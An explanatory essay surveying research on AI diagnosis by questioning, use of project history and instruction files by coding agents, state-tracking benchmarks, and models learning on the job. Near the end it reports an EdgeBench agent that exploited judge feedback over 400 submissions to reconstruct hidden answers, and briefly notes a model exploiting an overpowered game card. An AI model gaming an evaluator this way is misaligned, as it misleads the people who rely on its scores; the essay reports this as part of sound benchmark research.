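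A test that gives credit for good questions has to withhold necessary information and provide someone who can supply it but won't volunteer the answer. Medicine has such a test, since a doctor normally starts with a patient's short complaint and has to find out the rest.

### Diagnosis by asking questions

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into such a test. A physician or an AI system receives a short summary of the case and then asks for more details. Another model, the *gatekeeper*, reveals a finding only when explicitly asked for it. Visits and tests have a price, so requesting everything is expensive. Microsoft's system for the task, MAI-DxO, uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians, who suggest possible diagnoses and choose which questions to ask and which tests to order.

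Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced new results on 22 October, the day the study appeared in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version designed to limit costs still scored 81% on the difficult cases.

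These results are strong evidence that an AI system can start with too little information and obtain what it needs. They don't show how much of its lead came from asking better questions. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so a lack of domain knowledge accounted for some of their errors. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, in the study's own data, much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the simulated panel. Giving the complete case file to both the system and the physicians would help separate skill at diagnosis from skill at gathering information, because any lead that remained would come from diagnosis.

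The comparison also disadvantages the physicians because they were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would usually refer such cases to specialists or a team. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) similarly criticised an earlier version of the study because its physicians could not consult textbooks or colleagues. In that version, MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and the 21 physicians averaged 20%. The new study partly addresses this criticism by allowing references.

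Simulated cases also make it easier to gather information. The gatekeeper answers precise requests from a written case, while a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer truthfully. A doctor in the room with a patient may also notice something she never thought to ask about. Each simulated case has a known diagnosis, so there is always an answer to find. In the shop, the engineer who knew the explanation may have left without recording it.

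The difficult cases come from published articles, which models may have seen in training. That might help explain why MAI-DxO did slightly worse on the more typical cases, although those may also have contained less information. A correct diagnosis in a simulation also doesn't show that a patient would receive better treatment.

In a separate study in *Science*, a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Some of the experiments used the cases of patients whom the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston had already treated. The researchers graded the model's diagnosis at three points between the patient's arrival and admission to hospital. The patients were real, but hospital staff had already decided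 what to ask and which tests to run, so these experiments mainly tested the model's reasoning from the information staff had collected.

Microsoft plans to test both skills together at the same hospital. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. The company has not said when the study will begin.

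## Do project histories, decision records and instruction files help?

If the engineer has left the shop, nobody can tell the model why the duplicate check exists. The only remaining source is what the team wrote down while working.

### What a team records and what it leaves out

Most software teams use a version-control system such as Git. It stores every *commit*, a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a short message, and can show which commit last changed any line of code. Teams also keep issues, pull requests with reviewers' comments, documentation, and sometimes documents that explain design choices.

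These records usually show what changed and when, but often not why. *Code Digital Twin* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reasons for design decisions are typically hard to find in commit messages and issue threads. Others exist only in developers' heads, on whiteboards or in what people said at meetings. Rejected options are recorded even less often. If a colleague talks the team out of a design over lunch, no commit records the decision, and a model may later propose the same design as a new idea.

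History can also reveal connections between files that the code does not. Sehgal (2026), in *Stratum*, examined 752 bug fixes. The typical fix changed two files, and those files plus the ones they import directly made up less than 10% of the repository. But 47% of the pairs of files that developers changed together had no structural link through a chain of imports or through tests. Sehgal concludes that agents have to learn which files belong together from history and experience. But some of these pairs may be accidental, since developers sometimes put unrelated changes in one commit. An agent could find others by searching for a word that both files contain.

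Past fixes can also show what kind of solution a project accepts. *Lingxi*, a system described in the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), extracts design patterns and coding practices from earlier issues and their fixes, then uses them to guide new fixes.

### Giving agents past changes

*Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a project's history helps an agent find the files it has to change. The researchers gave two extra tools to LocAgent, an agent running on GPT-4o. One searched the messages of the last 7,000 commits before the test issue and could open any of those commits. The other searched short summaries of the 200 files that developers had edited most often. The researchers filtered out past issues whose text overlapped with the test issue, along with their commits, so that the agent could not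 look up the answer.

An attempt succeeded if the agent's top five files included every file that the real fix changed. On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 71.6% to 76.5%. It was 74.3% with only the commits and 72.8% with only the summaries. On 130 issues from a newer benchmark, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 66.2%, a difference of four issues.

In one case, Django's tool for updating databases generated programs that lacked a necessary import. Without the history, the agent stopped tracing the code too soon. A simple search of the commit messages for "migration" and "import" finds many earlier repairs to the same part of Django.

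The effect varied between projects:

| Project | Average commits in history | Issues | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | 43,900 | 34 | 76.5% | 82.4% |
| SymPy | 39,800 | 73 | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| Astropy | 31,200 | 22 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Django | 29,200 | 231 | 72.3% | 79.7% |
| scikit-learn | 25,100 | 32 | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Sphinx | 17,200 | 44 | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| pytest | 12,400 | 18 | 61.1% | 77.8% |
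| All others | 4,500 | 46 | 67.4% | 54.3% |

Wang and colleagues see a clear correlation between a rich history and a large gain, but among the seven named projects, the two with the shortest histories gained the most. A longer history could hardly have helped, because the tool never searched more than 7,000 commits. The correlation depends on the last row, where the agent lost six issues out of 46. The researchers suspect that a small or irrelevant history misled the agent, which is plausible but hard to establish from six issues.

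Finding the right files is only part of a fix. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether past work helps an agent solve the whole task. It paired 555 tasks with 4,869 earlier ones from the same repositories, and engineers checked how useful each earlier task was for the later one. In the Python projects used for the experiments, about 40% of the earlier tasks were of some use.

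The agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first worked through the earlier tasks in order. It then attempted the later task with no history, the full record of its earlier work, or condensed notes from a memory system. The table covers 133 tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three runs without history. The share solved equals the share solved without history, plus the points gained, minus the points lost.

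| What the agent received | Solved | Gained | Lost | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 35.3% | | | 185 |
| Full record of related tasks | 39.1% | 12.2 | 8.4 | 142 |
| The same, plus unrelated tasks | 37.3% | 11.2 | 9.2 | 115 |
| Full record of a longer history | 39.6% | 11.8 | 7.5 | 113 |
| Condensed notes on related tasks (A-Mem) | 40.4% | 11.4 | 6.3 | 178 |

History helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so the net gain was only two to five points. The gains came mainly from agents finding the right place within a file and editing it more precisely. Most of the losses came from agents reusing earlier work without checking whether it still applied, and this happened even when all the earlier tasks were related. The full records saved many steps, but agents had to read 16 to 33 million tokens per task, compared with about 6 million for the condensed notes.

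When Chen and colleagues let the agent use the web freely, it solved 93.3% of 344 tasks without any project history, because it could often find the original fixes online. Once they blocked those sources, it solved 73.2%. Researchers who test the value of history on public projects therefore have to hide everything that happened after the task, or they may mistake copying a fix for learning from the project's past.

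### Code written for the wrong version

Models can also misapply outdated knowledge from their training. Most programs rely on *libraries*, packages of code that other people maintain. A library's *interface*, the functions it offers and the inputs they accept, can change between versions. For example, version 2.0 of pandas, a popular library for working with tables, removed the `append` method that programmers had long used to add rows. Models learn from code written for many versions, so they may call a function that the project's version no longer has or does not have yet.

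*LibEvoBench* (2026) tracks which public functions each version of a library contains and what inputs they take. It tests whether models can complete a call in code from a real project, identify a function from a description, and write out a function's inputs from memory. Some prompts state the library's version, to test whether the model adjusts its answer. GPT-5.4 scored highest of 13 models, with 86.0 on one of the benchmark's measures, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

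A library call can look right and still fail when run. VersionExec, a benchmark introduced in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), therefore runs each program with both an older and a newer version of the library. It leaves out tasks where the generated program works with both, since they would not reveal version problems. The same paper describes an earlier test on eight libraries, in which giving models the documentation for the right version could improve their code.

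This kind of outdated knowledge is fairly easy to correct. A project's files usually list the library versions it uses, the documentation is often public, and a call to a missing function produces an error when the agent runs the code. A function that still exists but now behaves differently is more dangerous, because the program may run without an error and give the wrong result. A company's own documents are harder to check. If an old page describes the partner bank's reports as reliable, the model will get no error message showing that the page is wrong or outdated.

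### Which version is current?

A project's history contains every earlier state as well as the current one. In the hardest category of *CL-bench Life*, models had to work out which of several notes or revisions still applied. Yen and colleagues tested a related skill with real GitHub commits. They swapped two consecutive commits that changed the same lines, and the model had to find the swapped pair.

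Some changes are harder to follow than others. Wiggers (2026), in *StateBench*, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John hands Mary a knife just before a murder. A reader who misses that sentence will suspect the wrong person. Ai2, an American research institute, released the benchmark StateBench in November 2026 to measure which kinds of change models can follow. Its design appears in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Each problem gives several variables a starting value, lists a series of updates, and asks for the final values. There are four levels:

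| Level | Kind of update | Example | What determines the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Each variable keeps its first value | `x = 4` | The first statement about `x` |
| Aperiodic | A new value replaces the old one | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest statement about `x` |
| Soluble | The new value depends on the old one | `x = x + 5` | Every change since `x` last received a fixed value |
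| General finite | Variables exchange values | swap `x` and `y` | The changes to every variable that the value passed through |

The names come from algebra. If *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ are the updates, the final state depends on their combined effect, *w*₁ ∘ *w*₂ ∘ … ∘ *w*ₙ, where ∘ means "followed by". A system is aperiodic if, for every update or combination of updates *x*, there is some number *n* with

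*x*ⁿ = *x*ⁿ⁺¹

so that repeating *x* eventually makes no further difference. Setting a variable to 4 twice has the same effect as doing it once. Swaps never settle in this way, since the second swap undoes the first and the third restores it. Adding 5 doesn't settle either. StateBench starts again from zero when a sum reaches a maximum, like hours on a clock, so repeated additions go round in a circle.

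To compare the levels fairly, the researchers first generated sequences that mix swaps with fixed assignments. They then made easier versions by replacing the updates while keeping their positions and the number of variables the same, so differences in scores come from the kind of update. The sequences have between 8 and 64,000 updates, and each appears in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet cells and painted cubes.

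Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two levels. On the other two, they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two open models with 7 billion weights scored about 90% when new values replaced old ones, but did no better than chance on swaps at any length. These figures are generous because they come from each model's best format. Some small models were nearly perfect on the easiest problems in one format and near chance on the same problems written as spreadsheet cells.

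A model's design also matters. The researchers trained small models directly on these problems, with up to 256 updates per problem, and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers, the attention-based design that most language models use, did not fully learn the swaps even at the lengths they had trained on. On the easier levels, the better of two transformer versions worked up to about ten times the training length. Models with a *recurrent* part, which carries a running summary from one token to the next, solved the first three levels almost perfectly at every length but had limited success with swaps on longer sequences.

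These results are fairly encouraging for projects that replace one complete document with another, since the model needs only the latest version. Amendments are harder. If one message sets the number of retries to three, another adds two, and a third halves the result, the model has to find and apply all three messages. A team can make this easier by restating the whole rule whenever it changes.

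StateBench probably overstates the difficulty, because its inputs are almost all updates. A rule about retries might change ten times in ten years, and models can follow ten changes once they have found them. Changes spread over thousands of messages are still a problem, because the model must also recognise which messages change the rule.

### Questions about a workplace archive

*AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents find and combine facts in large collections of work documents. The benchmark has 362 questions about 9,664 real documents, which total 372 million tokens and cover eight fields, including law, finance and healthcare. Even the smallest collection, for business, has 22 million tokens, far more than any model can read at once.

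Each question requires evidence from several files, which may use different terms, units or time periods. The agent searches one collection with ordinary shell commands, does the calculations and submits a single number. Software can check the number, so no person or model has to judge it.

An agent wrote the questions. To make them hard, the researchers replaced names and key terms with indirect descriptions, so that a simple search would not lead straight to the evidence. They also dropped questions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could answer without the documents, and questions that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models all answered correctly. Human annotators reviewed the rest.

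The table shows the four best of eight models, with their results in three of the fields.

| Model | All 362 questions | Business (50) | Finance (39) | Law (35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% | 72.0% | 41.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7% | 38.0% | 53.8% | 62.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 50.0% | 38.0% | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.9% | 42.0% | 46.2% | 51.4% |

The ranking changes between fields, but each field has so few questions that each score has a margin of error of about 15 points. Gemini's large lead in business is unlikely to be chance, but most of the smaller differences could be. Its overall lead may be partly due to how the researchers chose the questions. They used GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek models to help filter out easy questions, so the test excludes some that those models could answer. They did not use Gemini, so the filtering may have removed fewer of the questions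 it could answer.

AGORA's documents are mostly official reports, statistical yearbooks and tables found on the web. They are messy, but they do not record how a team made its decisions. *CorporateBench* (Labutov, 2026) comes closer to internal communication, with generated documents for four imaginary firms of 12 to 10,000 employees. The facts about each firm change over time, and the largest collections contain over 230,000 documents that remain consistent with one another. The five models tested did worse as the collections approached a realistic size. Invented firms help researchers because the experimenter knows what was true at each moment, but their documents may lack the contradictions and half-finished discussions that make a real archive difficult.

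### Instruction files

An *instruction file* is a text file in a project's main folder, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software adds it to the context in every session, so the agent doesn't have to search for the information in it. The file typically contains a project overview, build and test commands, and coding conventions. Over 60,000 public repositories have one, and companies that make coding agents recommend them. A sentence in this file about the bank's false reports could protect the duplicate check in every later session.

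*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help. The researchers built a new benchmark, CTXBENCH, because the projects in older ones had no such files. It has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had added an instruction file. The files average 641 words. The study also used 300 tasks from 11 popular repositories in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.

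The four agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with a file it had written using its maker's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, each also attempted every task once with the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if it passed all the tests. The *p*-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were equally good.

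| Comparison | Tasks | Average difference in success | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's file and no file | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 |
| Agent's file and no file | CTXBENCH | −2 points | 0.37 |
| Developers' file and no file | CTXBENCH | +2.4 points | 0.21 |
| Developers' file and agent's file | CTXBENCH | about +4.4 points | 0.038 |

Instruction files written by agents did not help. Developers' files did significantly better than the agents' files. Compared with no file, they raised the success rate of every agent except Claude Code, but the overall improvement could be due to chance. Gloaguen and colleagues report the developers' lead over the agents' files as 7%, which is probably a relative figure, since the other differences imply a lead of about 4.4 percentage points.

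The agents' files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and the developers' files raised it by 19% on average. The paper's figures show GPT-5.2's cost rising 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, although the paper gives 19% as the maximum increase.

The agents cost more to run partly because they followed the instructions. They ran more tests, searched more files and used the tools that the developers recommended. For example, they used `uv`, a program for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. GPT-5.2 also wrote 14% to 22% more reasoning tokens.

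The overviews did not help agents navigate the code. Nearly all the files written by three of the four models contained an overview, as did eight of the developers' 12 files, but agents took no fewer steps to reach the first file that the real fix changed. GPT-5.1 mini even took longer, because it searched for the instruction file and reread it, although the file was already in its context.

### What the tests could not detect

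The agents' own files did not help, probably because an agent writes them from the repository, which it can also read during the task. Such a file saves some reading at most. Files written by stronger models did not help consistently either. When GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder used them, their results improved by 2% on SWE-bench Lite but worsened by 3% on CTXBENCH.

The result for developers' files is less conclusive. A gain of 2.4 points with *p* = 0.21 implies a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. The true range may be wider, because tasks from the same repository resemble one another and there were only 12 repositories. The study therefore rules out a large effect on these tasks but does not show that the files are useless.

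The task descriptions may also have hidden part of the benefit of instruction files. Many of the original issues were too vague to test, so a model rewrote each one as a detailed description with six sections, including the expected behaviour and a precise specification. It drew on the pull request, any linked issues and the developers' actual solution. The researchers checked that the descriptions did not give away the solution, but a good specification can still contain what a newcomer would otherwise have to ask an insider. If the description of the payment task said that a customer must never pay twice, even when the bank reports a failure, an instruction file could add little.

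Most of the tests were also new. A model wrote them to accept any correct solution, and the researchers revised those that required one particular way of writing the code. This made the tests fair, but an agent could still pass them while ignoring the project's conventions, for example by using the wrong package manager or putting a function in the wrong folder. In METR's review, maintainers rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, in some cases because the code broke the project's standards. An instruction file might prevent some of those rejections without changing the test results.

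The researchers also deleted the commit history from the CTXBENCH repositories, so the study did not test whether history helps. Without it, the instruction file was one of the few places where an agent could have found the reasons behind a design. But those reasons could affect the score only if a test depended on them, and the task description was supposed to contain everything the tests required.

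These objections apply less to the popular projects, where the agents worked from SWE-bench's existing descriptions and the instruction files still did not help. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to necessary instructions that aren't in the README, such as unusual conventions. This advice fits both sets of results. To find out whether such files carry an insider's knowledge, researchers could repeat the experiment with the developers' original issues and have maintainers judge the results.

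### Recording the reasons alongside the code

A short instruction file cannot hold the reason for every odd line in a large project. Peng and colleagues propose a more complete record, which they call a *Code Digital Twin*. It would link each part of a program to what it does, the concepts behind it and the reasons for its design. Building it would take three steps:

1. Language models and human experts extract the main concepts and functions from the documentation. Language models also summarise the code, starting with single functions and working up to whole modules.
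2. Language models search mailing lists, issue threads and similar material for design reasons, and put each one into a standard form.
3. Language models link the concepts, functions and reasons to the relevant code.

The record would then change whenever the code does. Developers could consult it directly, an assistant could retrieve parts of it for a task, or an agent could use it to maintain the software largely by itself. Peng and colleagues prefer keeping a separate record to training the model on this knowledge because the knowledge keeps changing and experts need to be able to inspect and correct it.

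The proposal is a framework and research agenda, with arguments but no measurements of whether the record would improve a model's work. The closest evidence, from studies of its individual parts, is mixed. Summaries of often-edited files improved Wang and colleagues' search only slightly, and the overviews in instruction files did not help agents find the right code sooner. Access to past commits helped somewhat more. None of these experiments tested a collection of design reasons, the part of the proposal that would matter most for the duplicate check.

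The third step would be difficult in the shop, because the thread about the March incident does not mention the code the engineer changed. A model could connect the two through her name and the date of her commit. But if it linked the thread to the wrong function, later readers might trust the mistake because it looked like an official explanation.

Someone also has to keep the reasons up to date. If the bank replaced its faulty system, the shop's code would not change, so a record updated only with the code would still list the check as necessary. Peng and colleagues suggest regular reviews, rewards for developers who contribute what they know, and tools that record how developers work as they write code, which would take less effort. Such a tool could have captured the engineer's edit in March, but she would still have had to write down what the bank had done.

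## Can a model build up expertise by working on a project?

A programmer who joined the shop would do better work in her tenth month than in her first, because she would have heard about the March incident and learned which tests to distrust. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this kind of learning on the job is much of what makes employees valuable, and that language models lack it.

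The opposing view is that long contexts and broad training may be enough. A model that can read a project's whole history at the start of each session doesn't need to remember it, and a model trained on enough kinds of work may have little left to learn in any particular workplace.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much useful knowledge comes only from doing the work. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that training data leaves out the trial and error behind such work, even when it includes the results. The answer also matters for safety. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) notes that if a model learned unfamiliar work after its release, it could gain dangerous abilities that earlier tests had missed.

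A model can learn from its work without any change to its weights, as long as something else carries the lesson forward. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers the options with one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = *U*ₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for anything stored outside them (such as notes), *e* for the latest experience, and *U* for the procedure that updates θ, *s* or both.

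### Keeping the full history

The simplest procedure leaves the model's weights unchanged. Software saves every message, file and tool result, and puts the whole record into the context for the next task. This can work because models can pick up a new task from examples in their context, as researchers showed on a large scale in 2020.

The record keeps everything until the context window fills, but models use very long contexts less reliably, and each task costs more to run than the last. The record also may not state what the model should learn from past work. If the engineer tells the model why the duplicate check exists, her explanation will still be there when someone asks for a refund feature, but the model will have to find it among everything else and work out again that refunds depend on the same false reports.

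### Writing notes and summarising

A memory system tries to save the lesson itself:

1. During or after a task, the model or another program picks out what seems worth keeping.
2. It saves this as text outside the context.
3. For the next task, software loads all the notes or retrieves those that best match the request.
4. The model uses the notes, and may correct or delete them afterwards.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems in *Continual Learning Bench*. In the simplest, the model keeps a notepad and updates it at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant for each new step. ACE maintains a "playbook" of lessons and updates it after each task.

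Many agents also use *compaction*. When a conversation approaches a set length, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that summary.

Notes and summaries leave out whatever the writer did not expect to need. After the engineer's explanation, a model might write "keep the duplicate check in the payment code". That note would protect the check but would not help with the refund feature. A note that the bank sometimes reports failure for completed charges would help with both, but to write it, the model would have to see that the bank's behaviour mattered more than the check.

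A model can perform much worse when it relies only on its own notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two setups on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with OpenAI's software. At a low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98%.

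So the model could work out the games, but in the standard setup it lost much of what it had learned. The comparison doesn't show whether the preserved reasoning or the compaction caused the improvement, because both changed together. With OpenAI's software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that current models can learn quickly from experience, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

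### Changing the weights

Developers can also train a model on its own work. This is *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model:

1. Developers turn records of the work into examples, each pairing an input with the output they want.
2. The model processes an example, and software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of that output.
3. The software shifts the weights slightly to make the output more likely, then repeats this with many more examples.
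4. Developers test the changed model on old and new tasks before putting it to work.

The lesson then takes up no space in the context, and the model can apply it without searching for it. Of the three methods, this one is most like the engineer's own memory.

The main drawback is forgetting. The same weights hold many kinds of knowledge, so changing them to teach the model one thing can damage what it knows about another. Research on training networks on one task after another described this problem, usually called *catastrophic forgetting*, in 1989. *Continual Learning Exam* describes several remedies from 2016 and 2017. Some discourage changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, some add new parts to the network, and others *replay* old examples alongside the new ones.

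de Masson d'Autume, Ruder and colleagues (2019), in *Episodic Memory in Lifelong Language Learning*, applied replay to a language model that learned from a stream of text. Their system occasionally trained on stored examples again, and also used them to adjust the model temporarily. Storing a random selection reduced the memory it needed by 50% to 90% with little loss of performance. Replay is harder for a company that buys its model from someone else, because it doesn't have the original training data. An alternative is to freeze the original weights and train a small added set for the new work.

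Fine-tuning can also make a model less truthful. In 2024, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned new facts slowly and became more likely to state falsehoods as they learned these facts. This may be because such training teaches models to assert things they have no basis for. In the experiment by Joren and colleagues, Mistral 7B similarly declined to answer far less often after training on question-and-answer pairs.

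More recent methods are designed to disturb less of what the model knows. Sparse memory fine-tuning, proposed by Jessy Lin and colleagues in 2025, changes only the small part of a model's memory that the new material uses most. In self-distillation, a 2026 method from Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, one copy of the model sees a worked example in its context, and a second copy, which doesn't see the example, learns to respond as the first does. In the shop's case, the first copy would read the March thread, and the second would learn to write payment code as if it had read the thread too. *Agent-Dice* combines the weight changes a model learns from several tasks, discarding those that conflict and favouring the important ones that the tasks share.

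Weights are also harder to inspect and correct than notes, which is why Peng and colleagues prefer a separate record. Removing an outdated belief from a model's weights would take more training, and nobody could confirm the removal just by reading the weights.

### Replaying a board game

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models get better with practice. The models play Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that they probably did not learn it in training. The benchmark covers the game's opening section, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. Each model received the rules, a card database and a map, and could take notes. It played the section 10 or 30 times and was told beforehand that only the last fifth of its games would count.

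When the benchmark came out in July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games. All three stayed far below an expert player who had achieved 20 objectives.

The game has a clear lesson for players to learn, which is to limit fatigue. Fatigue is damage that removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round and got fewer than eight rounds, while a random player loses 3.5 cards per round and gets about five rounds. The models kept pursuing objectives without first dealing with the creatures that drained their decks. They also tried few different decks, although the best might score twice as much as the worst.

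To test whether the models wrote poor notes or failed to use good ones, Epoch AI gave them advice from an experienced player. The models then achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, a modest gain given that the advice came close to telling them the answers. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions, which had a larger effect. The models therefore had trouble both discovering the strategy and turning general advice into good play.

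### What changed by October

A model's final score reflects both what it learned and how well it could play from the start. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a way to separate the two. One group of runs has ten games and another has two, and each run is scored by the better of its last two games. The *learning score* is the ten-game result minus the two-game result, which is the number of extra objectives the model gained through practice.

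At the end of July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained between two and three, so the launch report's title is out of date. Epoch AI also saw stronger models take better notes. However, more practice did not keep helping, and Epoch AI stopped doing runs of 18 games because they added so little.

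GPT-6 Astra made the largest jump in total score. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's profile page for one of the benchmark's developers, Astra got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let players avoid much of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. The best of the 13 people whose results Epoch AI counted used the same approach. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure broader learning, but finding such a shortcut is also a kind of learning that employers value.

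How the software handles a full context also affects the results. Epoch AI compared summarizing the context (compaction) at 250,000 tokens with summarizing it at about 90% of each model's window. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction happened earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. For three other models, the difference was less than five points. A summary can omit something the model needs, but it also removes distracting text, and which effect is larger seems to depend on the model.

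An outside audit by Generality Labs found that in July agents still left contradictions in their notes uncorrected and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. The auditors suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing. Its scores therefore show how models perform with little help, and the models might perform better with better software.

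### Twelve hours on one task

EdgeBench, from the research group ByteDance Seed, gives agents at least 12 hours to work on each of its 134 tasks, which include repairing software, analysing scientific data and proving theorems. Agents can run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge, which returns scores or other feedback. Zhu and colleagues recorded each agent's best score so far on each task, then averaged these scores over all the tasks.

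The average followed a *log-sigmoid* curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / [1 + (*t*ₘᵢd / *t*)^β]

*S*(*t*) is the average score after *t* hours, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling the curve approaches, *t*ₘᵢd is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and β controls how steeply the score rises.

For Claude Opus 4.8, the fitted values are *S*ₘₐₓ = 0.55, *t*ₘᵢd = 0.8 hours and β = 0.93. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model reaches half of its 55-point ceiling in 48 minutes. The formula gives 38.6 points after two hours and 50.9 after 12, close to the measured 39.0 and 51.3. Another 12 hours would add only about two points. Zhu and colleagues caution that the ceiling applies to the period they fitted and may not be permanent.

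Their explanation treats a task as a network of many small gains, such as a passed test or a proved lemma, each of which makes related ones easier to reach. If *x* is the share of the attainable score already gained, progress depends on what the agent has to build on, *x*, and on what remains to be gained, 1 − *x*:

d*x* / d(ln *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

Time appears as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of material to search. Solving the equation gives

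*x* / (1 − *x*) = (*t* / *t*ₘᵢd)^β

With β = 0.93, doubling the time multiplies the ratio of points gained to points remaining by about 1.9. Rearranging the equation gives the log-sigmoid curve.

The fit is very close, with an average *R*² of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but it is weak evidence for this particular explanation because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Their typical errors are about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this curve. Progress on individual tasks also looks very different from the average. In one run on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points.

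A best-so-far score can't fall, so with enough attempts it would rise through luck alone. To check for this, Zhu and colleagues compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend the same 12 hours on 17 tasks. One continuous run reached 43.0 points, while the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, reached 36.1.

The continuous run did better by 6.9 points, so luck cannot account for all the progress. But it kept its files as well as its experience, so it could have improved by adding to earlier work even if the model learned nothing along the way. Giving each new run the latest files but not the history would separate the two effects.

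A longer context helped even when the agent kept its files. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a context of a million tokens than with 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. This supports the view that a longer context can partly substitute for learning on the job, though the gains were measured within single long tasks.

Newer models also improve faster. On 18 tasks where models' first attempts scored about the same, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much over two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Zhu and colleagues estimate that this "learning speed" doubles about every three months. However, models with similar first attempts may still differ in general ability, just as a stronger programmer may fix a fault faster after reading the same error message because she already knew more.

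An agent can also use feedback to learn about the judge instead of the task. While developing EdgeBench, the researchers found an agent that made more than 400 submissions on a fluid-dynamics problem and used the reported errors to reconstruct the hidden answers. It got a perfect score of 1, while the best solution based on physics got 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such exploits.

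### Why the July results disagree

EdgeBench and EBR-bench, released within a week of each other, both tested Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models improved for hours on one benchmark but did not improve at all on the other.

On EdgeBench, an agent keeps revising the same piece of work. It can undo a bad change, and only its best result counts. In Earthborne Rangers, every game starts from the beginning, so a model benefits from earlier games only through its notes and whatever is still in its context. It also has to discover the objectives, and it may be unable to undo an early mistake.

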